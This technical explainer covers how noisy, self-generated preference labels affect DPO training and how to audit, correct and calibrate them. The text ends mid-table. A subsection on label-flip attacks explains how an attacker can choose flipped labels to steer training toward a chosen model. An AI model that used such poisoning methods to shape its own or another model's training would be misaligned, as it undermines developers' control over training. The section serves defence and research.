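# Noisy preference labels in self-training: filtering, weighting and cross-checking a model's own judgements

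## How a model comes to train on its own preference labels

Developers train language models on preference labels, which record which of two responses is better. A label is noisy if it is wrong or unreliable. This training usually comes after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, and it aims to make the responses more helpful and less harmful. People originally supplied the labels, which is slow and expensive. In self-training, the model itself or another model supplies them, and the developer trains on them as though people had made them. This removes most of the cost, but a mistaken label can then be used to train the next version of the model, which may go on to label more data.

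This practice is now common. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in November 2026, describes most of the popular preference datasets as synthetic, with a strong model rating other models' outputs to pick a winner and a loser. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude constructs several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, that can be used to train later versions.

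### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, one marked as chosen ($y_w$, the winner) and one as rejected ($y_l$, the loser). The label is only that mark, a single bit. To learn from it, a training method needs some rule that connects the quality of responses with the choices people make between them. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a numerical score, or reward, and sets the probability that the first response beats the second to

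$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses, $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, called the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95.

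The older way to use such pairs was to fit a separate reward model to them and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They started from the same goal, high reward without straying far from a frozen reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before preference training. For any given reward function, the best model under that goal takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

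$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In this formula, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response. The constant $\beta$ (often about 0.1) sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's.

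What is left, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, is the implicit reward. It is positive for a response that training has made more probable and negative for one that training has made less probable. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

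where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. A pair adds almost nothing to the loss when the model favours the chosen response by a wide margin. It adds $\log 2$, about 0.69, when the margin is zero, and steadily more as the model's order runs further against the label.

### One prompt through one round

A round of self-training has four steps: generate responses, label pairs of them, select or weight the pairs, and train on them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a fairly simple version of this loop in *Spread Preference Annotation*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of the public UltraFeedback dataset. They then gave it new prompts in three batches of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000. For each prompt, the current model generated two responses, and the one with the higher implicit reward, measured against the initial model,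 was labelled as preferred.

Suppose the prompt is a question about the year the Titanic sank (the log-probabilities below are invented). Response A correctly gives 1912 in one short sentence, and response B gives 1915 in a fluent paragraph. The current model's log-probability for A is −12 and the initial model's was −15, a gain of 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ A has an implicit reward of 0.3. For B, the log-probabilities are −80 and −88, a gain of 8, so its implicit reward is 0.8. The margin of 0.5 gives B a preference probability of $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, so the model wrongly labels B as the chosen response.

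Training comes next. Rafailov and colleagues worked out the gradient of the DPO loss, which for a single pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The optimiser moves the model's parameters against this gradient, which means along the direction in the square brackets, favouring the chosen response over the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front weights the pair. Kim and colleagues reset the reference model to the current model at the start of each round, so at the first step both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is exactly one half. This step favours the 1915 answer over the 1912 answer. Swapping the label changes only the sign of the bracket, so the step would have the same length but the opposite direction.

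As training goes on, the gradients from a correct label and a flipped one still point in opposite directions, but their sizes diverge. If $m$ is the margin in favour of the response that really is better, a correct label pushes $m$ up with weight $\sigma(-m)$, and a flipped label pushes it down with weight $\sigma(m)$. At $m = 1$, the correct label has a weight of 0.27 and the flipped one 0.73. A flipped label therefore has the most effect on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues had a good reason to include the weight, since their models could degenerate without it, but its usefulness depends on the label being correct.

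The same formulas give a rough estimate of the combined effect of many flips. If a large group of similar pairs all have margin $m$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of their labels are flipped, the average push is $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$. It starts at $0.5 - \varepsilon$ and reaches zero when $\sigma(m) = 1 - \varepsilon$. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the push starts at 60% of its noise-free strength and reaches zero at a margin of about 1.4, where the model still prefers the better answer. But errors can also cluster. If a judge favours fluent paragraphs over short correct answers, more than half the labels could be wrong on one type of question, and the model would learn the reversed order there.

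The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both, and lowers the rejected one's more. A step on the mislabelled Titanic pair can therefore reduce the loss without making the 1915 answer more likely, as long as the 1912 answer's probability falls by more.

The labelling step fits into the same algebra. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, wrote the label as a number $z$, equal to 1 if the first response wins and 0 if the second does, and the loss for a pair as

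$$-z \log \sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2) - (1-z) \log \sigma(\hat r_2 - \hat r_1).$$

A flip replaces $z$ with $1 - z$. Labelling by implicit reward amounts to holding the model fixed and picking the $z$ that makes this loss smaller. The label therefore always agrees with the labelling model's own ranking, and the loss under that model never exceeds $\log 2$, even when the label is wrong. In that model's rewards, only the size of the margin can indicate a mistake, because its sign always matches the label.

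### Where the labels come from

The judge that assigns the labels can take several forms, the most literal being the model itself with a marking scheme in its prompt. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading responses. The resulting model, M1, wrote four responses to each new prompt. It graded each response three times out of a possible five points, with a point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and discarded ties. Training on 3,964 such pairs gave M2, and training on 6,942 pairs labelled by M2 gave M3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for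 M2 and 20.44% for M3. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which led Yuan and colleagues to think that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

Kim et al. and Wang et al. both argue that this kind of prompting works only for large, already well-aligned models. For models of around 7 billion parameters, they instead take the label from the implicit reward, as in the Titanic example, so the model doesn't have to write a verdict. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a theoretical paper from 2026, uses a simpler reward, the model's plain log-probability, with no reference model. It calls the loop "entirely self-contained" because the current model determines its own reward.

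A reward model can also label extra data for its own training, before any language model learns from it. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to read a prompt with two responses and output the letter of the better one. They used it to label new pairs, kept those where it assigned its chosen letter a probability of at least 0.8, added them to the human-labelled pairs and trained again. A version built on Llama 3 8B began with one-sixteenth of the human labels. Over three rounds, its average accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, rose from 68.8% to 84.2%, compared with 86.2% for a model trained on all the human labels.

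In the remaining arrangement, a small model labels data for a larger one. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained the 125-million-parameter OPT-125M on part of a human-labelled dataset and used its implicit reward to label the rest. They then trained models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on those labels. According to a separate reward model, these did about as well as models trained on the human labels, or better. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of model on 100 prompts, it chose each nearly equally often. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) kept the arrangement but gave the small model a scoring output, which they trained directly on the Bradley–Terry probability. The larger model still learns from the small model's labelling errors, although it does not grade itself.

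Some recent preference datasets are built without a judge. Lambert describes the data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, in which every chosen response came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and every rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The label records which model wrote the response, so it is wrong whenever the smaller model wrote the better one.

### What makes a label wrong

Anyone can look up the answer to the Titanic question. Most prompts in preference data have no such answer, and responses are judged by what people prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these labels as judgements that people make under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry. Some annotators reward length because it resembles helpfulness, or reward confidence even when the answer is false. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits an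 annotator's error into the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and noise that varies from session to session.

"Wrong" means little without a reference standard, such as a majority of annotators, a stronger judge or a checkable answer. A label error, or flip, is a pair whose marked order is the reverse of the standard's. The choice of standard can matter a great deal. Tao and Li looked at pairs where their small model contradicted the human label, and nearly half of the responses it had chosen were of higher quality by their measure. All of those choices would count as errors if the human labels were the standard.

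Other flips would count as flips under almost any standard. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a version of UltraFeedback. The prompt asks for the topic of a text as a single integer from 1 to 14, with no other output. The chosen response starts with the correct number, 13, but continues with a string of invented problems and solutions, many of them misclassified. The method in *RE-PO* estimated a probability of about 0.04 that this label was right.

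A hard pair has a right answer that the current judge finds difficult to see. For example, one of two long derivations might drop a minus sign on the ninth line. A pair that is hard for a 125-million-parameter judge may be easy for a larger one. An ambiguous pair is one on which competent people disagree or see no difference, and a better judge does not settle it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the pairs in two human-labelled datasets, mostly because their tastes differed or the prompt was unclear. In one pair, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long, neither of which is a mistake.

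*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines disagreement more narrowly than Zhang and colleagues do. It treats a pair as an error when the chosen response has a lower quality grade than the rejected one, and as a disagreement when annotators accept the same order but differ over how far apart the responses are. Zhang and colleagues also count cases where annotators disagree about which response is better, which is what makes a pair ambiguous in the sense used here.

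A small margin between two responses can come from an error in the label, or from a pair that is hard to judge or ambiguous. A hard pair may still carry the correct label. An ambiguous pair may have no true order for a label to reverse, unless the standard is a vote, in which case a reversed label is one that sides with the minority. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings and found a gap of less than one point in about half of UltraFeedback. Developers commonly discard such pairs as noise, but Pang and colleagues argue that they still hold useful information.

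Two terms from older work on image classifiers recur in this field. Small-loss selection, used in *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), keeps the training examples on which a model's loss is lowest, because networks tend to fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to wrong labels that the network itself predicted. This makes the network more confident in those labels and more resistant to change.

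A developer who doubts a label can drop the pair, give it less weight in the loss, reverse the label, replace the label with a probability between 0 and 1, or ask another model to judge the pair.

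## Estimating how many labels are wrong, and in what way

The choice among these remedies depends on how many of a dataset's labels are wrong and where the errors occur. Some training losses also need the noise rate, $\varepsilon$, as an input. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, call the true rate unobservable in practice and treat it as a setting to tune. Measuring it exactly would require relabelling the whole dataset, but relabelling a few hundred pairs gives a usable estimate.

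### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, the reference standard is the auditor, either a panel of annotators or a stronger model. The developer draws pairs at random from the data meant for the next round of training, hides the existing labels and asks the auditor which response is better. The order of the two responses should be random too, because AI judges can favour a response for its position in the prompt. The share of pairs on which the auditor contradicts the label is the observed disagreement, $d$. For $n$ pairs, an approximate 95% interval is

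$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}.$$

If the auditor contradicts 50 labels out of 200, $d$ is 25%, plus or minus 6 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs. The auditor should also be allowed to answer that there is no clear difference, because an auditor who has to guess on ambiguous pairs will contradict about half of the labels on those pairs, which inflates the estimate.

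If the auditor is a panel, the developer should keep the individual votes. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of AI judges on tasks such as summarising code, found that when human raters disagreed, merging their ratings into one label often made the AI judges appear to match or surpass people.

The sample used to estimate $\varepsilon$ must also be random. Flagging suspicious pairs is a good way to find errors, but the error rate among flagged pairs overstates the rate in the whole dataset. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. It measured how a language model's confidence in each label changed when similar pairs appeared in the prompt as examples, and flagged the 5.3% of pairs with the most unusual changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as auditor,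 found fault with 32.4% of the flagged pairs but only 14.9% of 1,490 pairs drawn at random.

### Correcting for the auditor's own mistakes

Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose the auditor is wrong on a share $a$ of pairs, whether or not the label is wrong. A disagreement then means either that the label is wrong and the auditor right, or the reverse, so

$$d = \varepsilon(1-a) + (1-\varepsilon)a, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{d-a}{1-2a}.$$

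With $d = 0.30$ and $a = 0.10$, the estimated noise rate is $0.20/0.80 = 0.25$.

This is a special case of a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the general form, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies to AI judges, the auditor has two error rates:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Here $q_1$ is the share of wrong labels that the auditor catches and $q_0$ is the share of correct labels that it accepts. Setting both to $1-a$ gives the simpler formula. The general form matters most for a lenient auditor. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested AI judges on transaction agents, and the judge caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. As an illustration, the paper estimates that if such a judge reported a defect rate of 10%, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. If it reported no defects, no correction could recover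 the true rate.

To estimate $a$, the developer runs the auditor on a trusted set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. It measured the error rates of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges on a random tenth of the votes and used the rest as the test set. The trusted set should be a random sample of the data being audited. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that the correction goes wrong when the auditor's errors depend on the item and the trusted set has a different mix of items. A developer who measures $a$ on easy pairs will underestimate it and so count some of the auditor's mistakes as wrong labels.

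The correction also widens the interval. With 200 pairs and $d = 0.30$, the sampling error is 6.4 points, and dividing by $1 - 2a = 0.8$ raises it to 7.9. If the estimate of $a$ comes from only 100 trusted pairs, the error in that estimate brings the total to nearly 9 points. With an auditor who is wrong 40% of the time, the divisor is 0.2 and the sampling error grows fivefold. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounted for both sources of error by resampling. It redrew the data and the classifier's measured error rates 10,000 times, applied the formula each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Such intervals can be too wide to use. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the interval for the corrected difference between two test conditions ran from −0.146 to +0.197, so even the sign of the difference was uncertain.

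### Why shared biases lead to underestimates

The simple formula holds only if the auditor's mistakes are independent of the label errors. Let $c$ be the share of pairs on which the label and the auditor are both wrong. They agree on those pairs, so the observed disagreement is

$$d = \varepsilon + a - 2c.$$

Independence means $c = \varepsilon a$. But suppose the judge and auditor both favour long responses, and the auditor is wrong only on pairs whose labels are also wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $a = 0.10$, $c$ is 0.10 and $d$ is 0.15. The formula then gives a noise rate of about 6%, when the true rate is 25%. The correction makes the estimate worse because it subtracts auditor mistakes that never appeared as disagreements.

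The risk is greatest when the auditor is closely related to the judge or was trained on the labels it checks. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and found that it ranked 25% of pairs in HH-RLHF, and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the opposite way from their labels. Many of these labels were probably wrong, because reversing them raised the win rate of a DPO-trained model over its starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. But if annotators made the same mistake consistently enough for the reward model to learn it, this method would miss those wrong labels.

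Some cleaning methods do not estimate the noise rate. One method in *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of ways to clean preference data, averages the margins from eight reward models and treats the $p$% of pairs with the lowest averages as wrong. The developer chooses $p$ in advance.

Auditors from several developers are less likely to share every bias. Song and colleagues repeated their audit of HH-RLHF's test split with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Any two of the three auditors gave the same verdict on 60–68% of cases, and all three agreed on 48%. They differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. Song and colleagues warn that agreement between models may still partly reflect what they have in common, so a trusted set labelled by people remains useful.

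### Noise rates for current judges

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected published error rates from earlier papers in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. Crowd workers were wrong on 19–37% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and AI judges on 15–34%. Reward models had error rates of 21–37% across four datasets. Gao and colleagues summarised the range as 20–40%, and Wang and colleagues repeated it in 2026, although most of the underlying measurements date from 2023.

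Recent judges still disagree with people about as often on at least one demanding task. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submitted a dataset and a question, then voted between two complete analyses without knowing which models had written them. On 500 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro matched the human vote 66–67% of the time, so they disagreed with it about 33% of the time, plus or minus 4 points.

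Only part of that third is judge error. People chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of cases, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. The judges favoured the analysis with more tool calls more often than people did. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Each judge chose the more correct report in 68–78% of these cases, while people did so in 40.5%. This comparison favours the judges, because they had decided which report was more correct. Still, a developer who wants sound statistics might reasonably prefer some of the judges' labels to the human ones.

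The standard makes a large difference even for a single dataset, as the results for HH-RLHF show:

| Standard applied to the human labels | Labels contradicted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, random training pairs (Song and colleagues) | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, random test pairs (Song and colleagues) | 18.4% |
| Reward model trained on the same labels (*RLTHF*) | 25% |
| Qwen and Gemma models choosing the better response, test pairs (Song and colleagues) | about 37% |

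Part of the gap probably comes from asking the models different questions. Gemini saw each pair beside a similar pair with a conflicting label and had to decide whether either label was wrong, so it didn't have to flag ambiguous pairs. The Qwen and Gemma models had to choose a winner for every pair. The labels that Gemini rejected do look less reliable than the rest. After Song and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full dataset, it still disagreed with the labels on 59% of the rejected pairs, compared with 29% of clean pairs.

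### Telling the kinds of error apart

Two datasets with the same noise rate can need different treatment. Researchers most often simulate **uniform random flips**, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swapped the responses in each pair independently at rates from 0 to 30%. Careless clicks and some weaknesses of AI judges produce errors like these. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typing errors to the text that AI judges assessed. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 1.2% for a Gemma model to 10.7% for a Llama model.

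**Flips on close pairs** happen when the judge is unsure which response is better. Gao and colleagues simulated them by giving the correct label with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward and $\gamma$ sets the noise level. With $\gamma = 1$, the label is wrong 38% of the time at a difference of 0.5 and 5% of the time at a difference of 3.

**Errors from an inaccurate reward model** also concentrate on close pairs. Gao and colleagues added normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\delta$ to each response's score. This reverses the order of two responses whose scores differ by $\Delta$ with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/(\sqrt{2}\,\delta))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A fixed reward model repeats its mistake when asked again, whereas an unsure judge may change its answer.

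**Systematic bias** pushes labels in a consistent direction, for instance towards longer responses, and can occur even when labellers are careful. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) simulated a labeller who used the same four criteria as an expert, including correctness and verbosity, but weighted them differently. The two agreed on 73% of pairs. The researchers chose the weights to produce agreement between 70% and 80%, so the figure illustrates the effect but does not estimate how common it is.

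The remaining kind is **deliberate flips** by someone who wants to change what the model learns.

To tell these apart, the developer computes the error rate separately for different margins, lengths and topics:

| Kind of error | Likely pattern in the audit |
|---|---|
| Uniform random flips | Similar error rate at every margin, length and topic |
| Flips on close pairs | Error rate falls as the margin grows; many labels change on a second pass |
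| Inaccurate reward model | Error rate falls as the margin grows; labels stay the same on a second pass |
| Bias towards length | More errors where the longer response won, even at wide margins |
| Deliberate flips | Errors may cluster in one data source or topic, with no ordinary cause |

The margin should come from the auditor's ratings of the two responses. A judge that overrates long answers will assign wide margins to pairs it mislabels for that reason, so those errors would not look like errors on close pairs.

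Suppose an audit of 200 pairs finds 40 errors. The judge preferred the longer response in 140 pairs, with 36 errors (26%), and the shorter one in 60 pairs, with 4 errors (7%). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 19–33% and 0–13%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should still repeat the comparison within each topic before attributing the errors to length, since long answers may be more common in topics where the judge makes more errors.

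*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) found that a Llama 3.3 judge's noise varied between reasoning tasks, and attributed much of it to tasks on which the judge could not tell which answer was correct. Using Claude 4.5 as the judge reduced the problem. When changing the judge lowers the error rate, this suggests that the pairs were hard to judge rather than ambiguous.

These breakdowns need larger samples. With 50 pairs in a group and an estimated error rate of 25%, the confidence interval is plus or minus 12 points. The developer can draw a fixed number of pairs from each group and weight the groups by their share of the dataset to estimate the overall error rate.

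### What a given noise rate costs

Gao and colleagues ran an early controlled study of how noise affects the trained model. For each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They generated eight responses to each prompt with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and grouped them at random into four pairs. They then labelled the pairs, simulating one of three sources of noise: uniform flips, flips on close pairs, or an inaccurate reward model. Finally, they trained the smaller model with DPO at noise rates up to 50% and measured how often its responses beat those of the version before DPO.

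Adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but purely random labels made the model worse. This pattern fits the previous section's estimate of the average push, which starts at $0.5 - \varepsilon$. Going from 10% to 20% noise removes a quarter of that push, and going from 40% to 50% removes all that is left.

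At equal noise rates, the three sources did similar damage, though filtering by confidence helped only against the two whose errors fall mostly on close pairs. Gao and colleagues did not simulate a consistent preference, such as a bias towards length, and did not mix sources. A developer whose audit has found a systematic bias can therefore take little reassurance from the result.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, supplied a theory for random flips and flips on close pairs. In their model, each example is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the examples form two clusters that call for opposite preferences. The concentration $\gamma$ (unrelated to Gao and colleagues' $\gamma$) measures how tight the clusters are. If the clusters are also far enough apart, then after a limited number of training steps on $N$ examples the error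 on new examples stays close to zero as long as

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

More data and tighter clusters bring the tolerable noise rate closer to 50%. When the clusters are loose or close together, the data needed grows at least in proportion to $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is 2.8 times its clean-label value at 20% noise, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. It grows because flips reduce the average signal to $1-2\varepsilon$ of its original size without reducing the random variation between examples. The auditor's formula has $1-2a$ in its denominator for the same reason.

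Im and Li checked the theory by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements that either express a trait or do not. The model's internal representations separated the two kinds of statement well for "willingness to make acausal trades" and much less well for "desire to remove safety precautions". The model stayed accurate at higher noise rates on the better-separated trait. A 3-billion-parameter model separated both traits less well and tolerated less noise, so the same labels can do more harm to a weaker model. These are simple classification tasks, and the multipliers may not apply to long, open-ended responses.

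### Label-flip attacks

Both studies chose at random which labels would be wrong. Im and Li expect more damage when someone chooses them deliberately. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses this case for DPO with a log-linear model, which scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. A correct label and its flipped version push the gradient in opposite directions, with weights $\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(m)$. These weights always add up to one, so in this model a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of each flip in advance and look for a set that steers training towards a chosen model.

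The same property limits the attack. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss, summed over all pairs, at the model the attacker wants. Reaching that model exactly takes at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips. For ordinary language models, the shift generally changes during training, so the advance calculation is no longer exact.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested defences on 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, a rate they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. Their main defence removes the pairs whose flips would shift the gradient most. In a near-best case, where the attacker had flipped exactly those pairs, removal cut the trained model's divergence from a cleanly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular target model, the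 divergence was 0.118 when removal was combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and 0.130 with the penalty alone.

A random audit can miss a small attack. If an attacker flips 1% of labels, a sample of 200 pairs has a 13% chance of containing no flipped labels, and otherwise will usually contain only a few, mixed in with ordinary errors. A developer who suspects tampering should audit each data source separately and take an extra sample of the pairs with the largest potential effect. In the log-linear model, that effect depends on the two responses and not on which one is labelled the winner, so an attacker cannot disguise it by flipping the label.

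## Choosing a confidence signal and testing it

An audit estimates how many labels are wrong, but to drop or down-weight particular pairs, a developer also needs a score for each one. The usual score is the judge's confidence, its estimated probability that its label is right. In the Titanic example, the model gave the 1915 answer a 0.62 probability of being better, so the wrong label came with a confidence score that took no extra work to get. Other scores come from running the judge again, using other judges, or reading the judge's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing its output. These methods take widely different amounts of work, but the developer can test them all on the same trusted set.

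### Testing a score on trusted pairs

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and measured accuracy. Of the labels with a confidence near 0.8, about 80% should be right. To check this, the developer runs the judge on the trusted set, sorts the pairs into bands by confidence and counts the correct labels in each band. Here is an invented example with 400 pairs:

| Confidence band | Pairs | Average confidence | Labels correct |
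|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 21 (53%) |
| 0.6–0.7 | 60 | 0.65 | 35 (58%) |
| 0.7–0.8 | 80 | 0.75 | 51 (64%) |
| 0.8–0.9 | 100 | 0.85 | 71 (71%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 120 | 0.96 | 96 (80%) |

This judge is overconfident in every band, and most of all in the highest one. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of pairs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

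For this table it is 0.118, or about 12 points. Even the largest band has only 120 pairs, so its accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for filtering. The judge in the table is right on 68.5% of pairs. If it gave every label a confidence of 0.685, its calibration error would be zero, but the score could not separate correct labels from wrong ones. This separation is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The bands in the table have an AUROC of 0.62.

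### Recalibrating the score

If the trusted set reveals a steady pattern of overconfidence, the developer can correct it. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, by logistic regression on the trusted pairs:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b,$$

where $p$ is the original confidence and $p'$ the corrected one. For the band averages above, $a$ is about 0.42 and $b$ about 0.09. A confidence of 0.96 becomes 0.81, and one of 0.99 becomes 0.88. The developer should fit the correction on half of the trusted set and draw up the table again on the other half.

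Recalibration changes how many pairs pass a fixed cut. In the example, 220 of the 400 pairs have an original confidence above 0.8. After recalibration, only pairs that started above about 0.956 pass the same cut. As long as $a$ is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the pairs or the AUROC. A developer who keeps the most confident 40% of pairs will therefore keep the same ones with or without it.

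*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports a much larger shift in the opposite direction. Li studied how to estimate the better response from the votes of many judges, and did not train a language model on the results. On JudgeBench, a test set in which one response in each pair is objectively correct, a majority vote of 38 judges had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 15% of pairs. After Li applied beta calibration, which resembles Platt scaling but has a third parameter, 99.9% of pairs reached that threshold.

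The corrected vote was also right on every pair, up from 70%, which is a larger gain than adjusting a single score should produce. A likely explanation is that Li's data listed the correct response first in every pair, so the calibrator could learn to predict that the first response wins, whatever the votes were. The same flaw would undermine Li's finding that 30 labelled pairs are enough to fit the correction. A developer can avoid it by randomising the order of the responses before fitting, or by calibrating the confidence in the chosen label instead of the probability that the first response wins.

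Li also tested more than ten signals that might identify unreliable comparisons from information about the comparison itself, such as the annotator's proficiency in English, signs of fatigue and the number of reviews. The tests used six preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and votes from Chatbot Arena. Li found that weighting comparisons by these signals had no measurable benefit, and on UltraFeedback and the original Arena votes even the best signal made predictions worse. Information about each judge's reliability did help. These results do not rule out a benefit in training, but they are a reason to test such a signal on the trusted set before using it to weight training data.

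### Scores from a single judgement

When a judge answers with a letter, the cheapest signal is the probability of that letter. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the model's raw scores for the two letters, the probability of A is

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}},$$

and the confidence is the larger of $p(A)$ and $p(B)$. He and colleagues used this signal when they kept pairs above 0.8. It needs no extra computation, only access to the token probabilities. It works less well for a judge that reasons in writing first, because by the time the judge reaches the letter, its own text has usually settled the answer. A developer without access to the probabilities can ask the judge to state a confidence from 0 to 100.

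Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which first appeared in August 2025, compared these signals on 350 JudgeBench pairs. They also asked each judge the same question ten times and used the share of answers that matched the majority. The calibration errors, in points, were:

| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Ten answers | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
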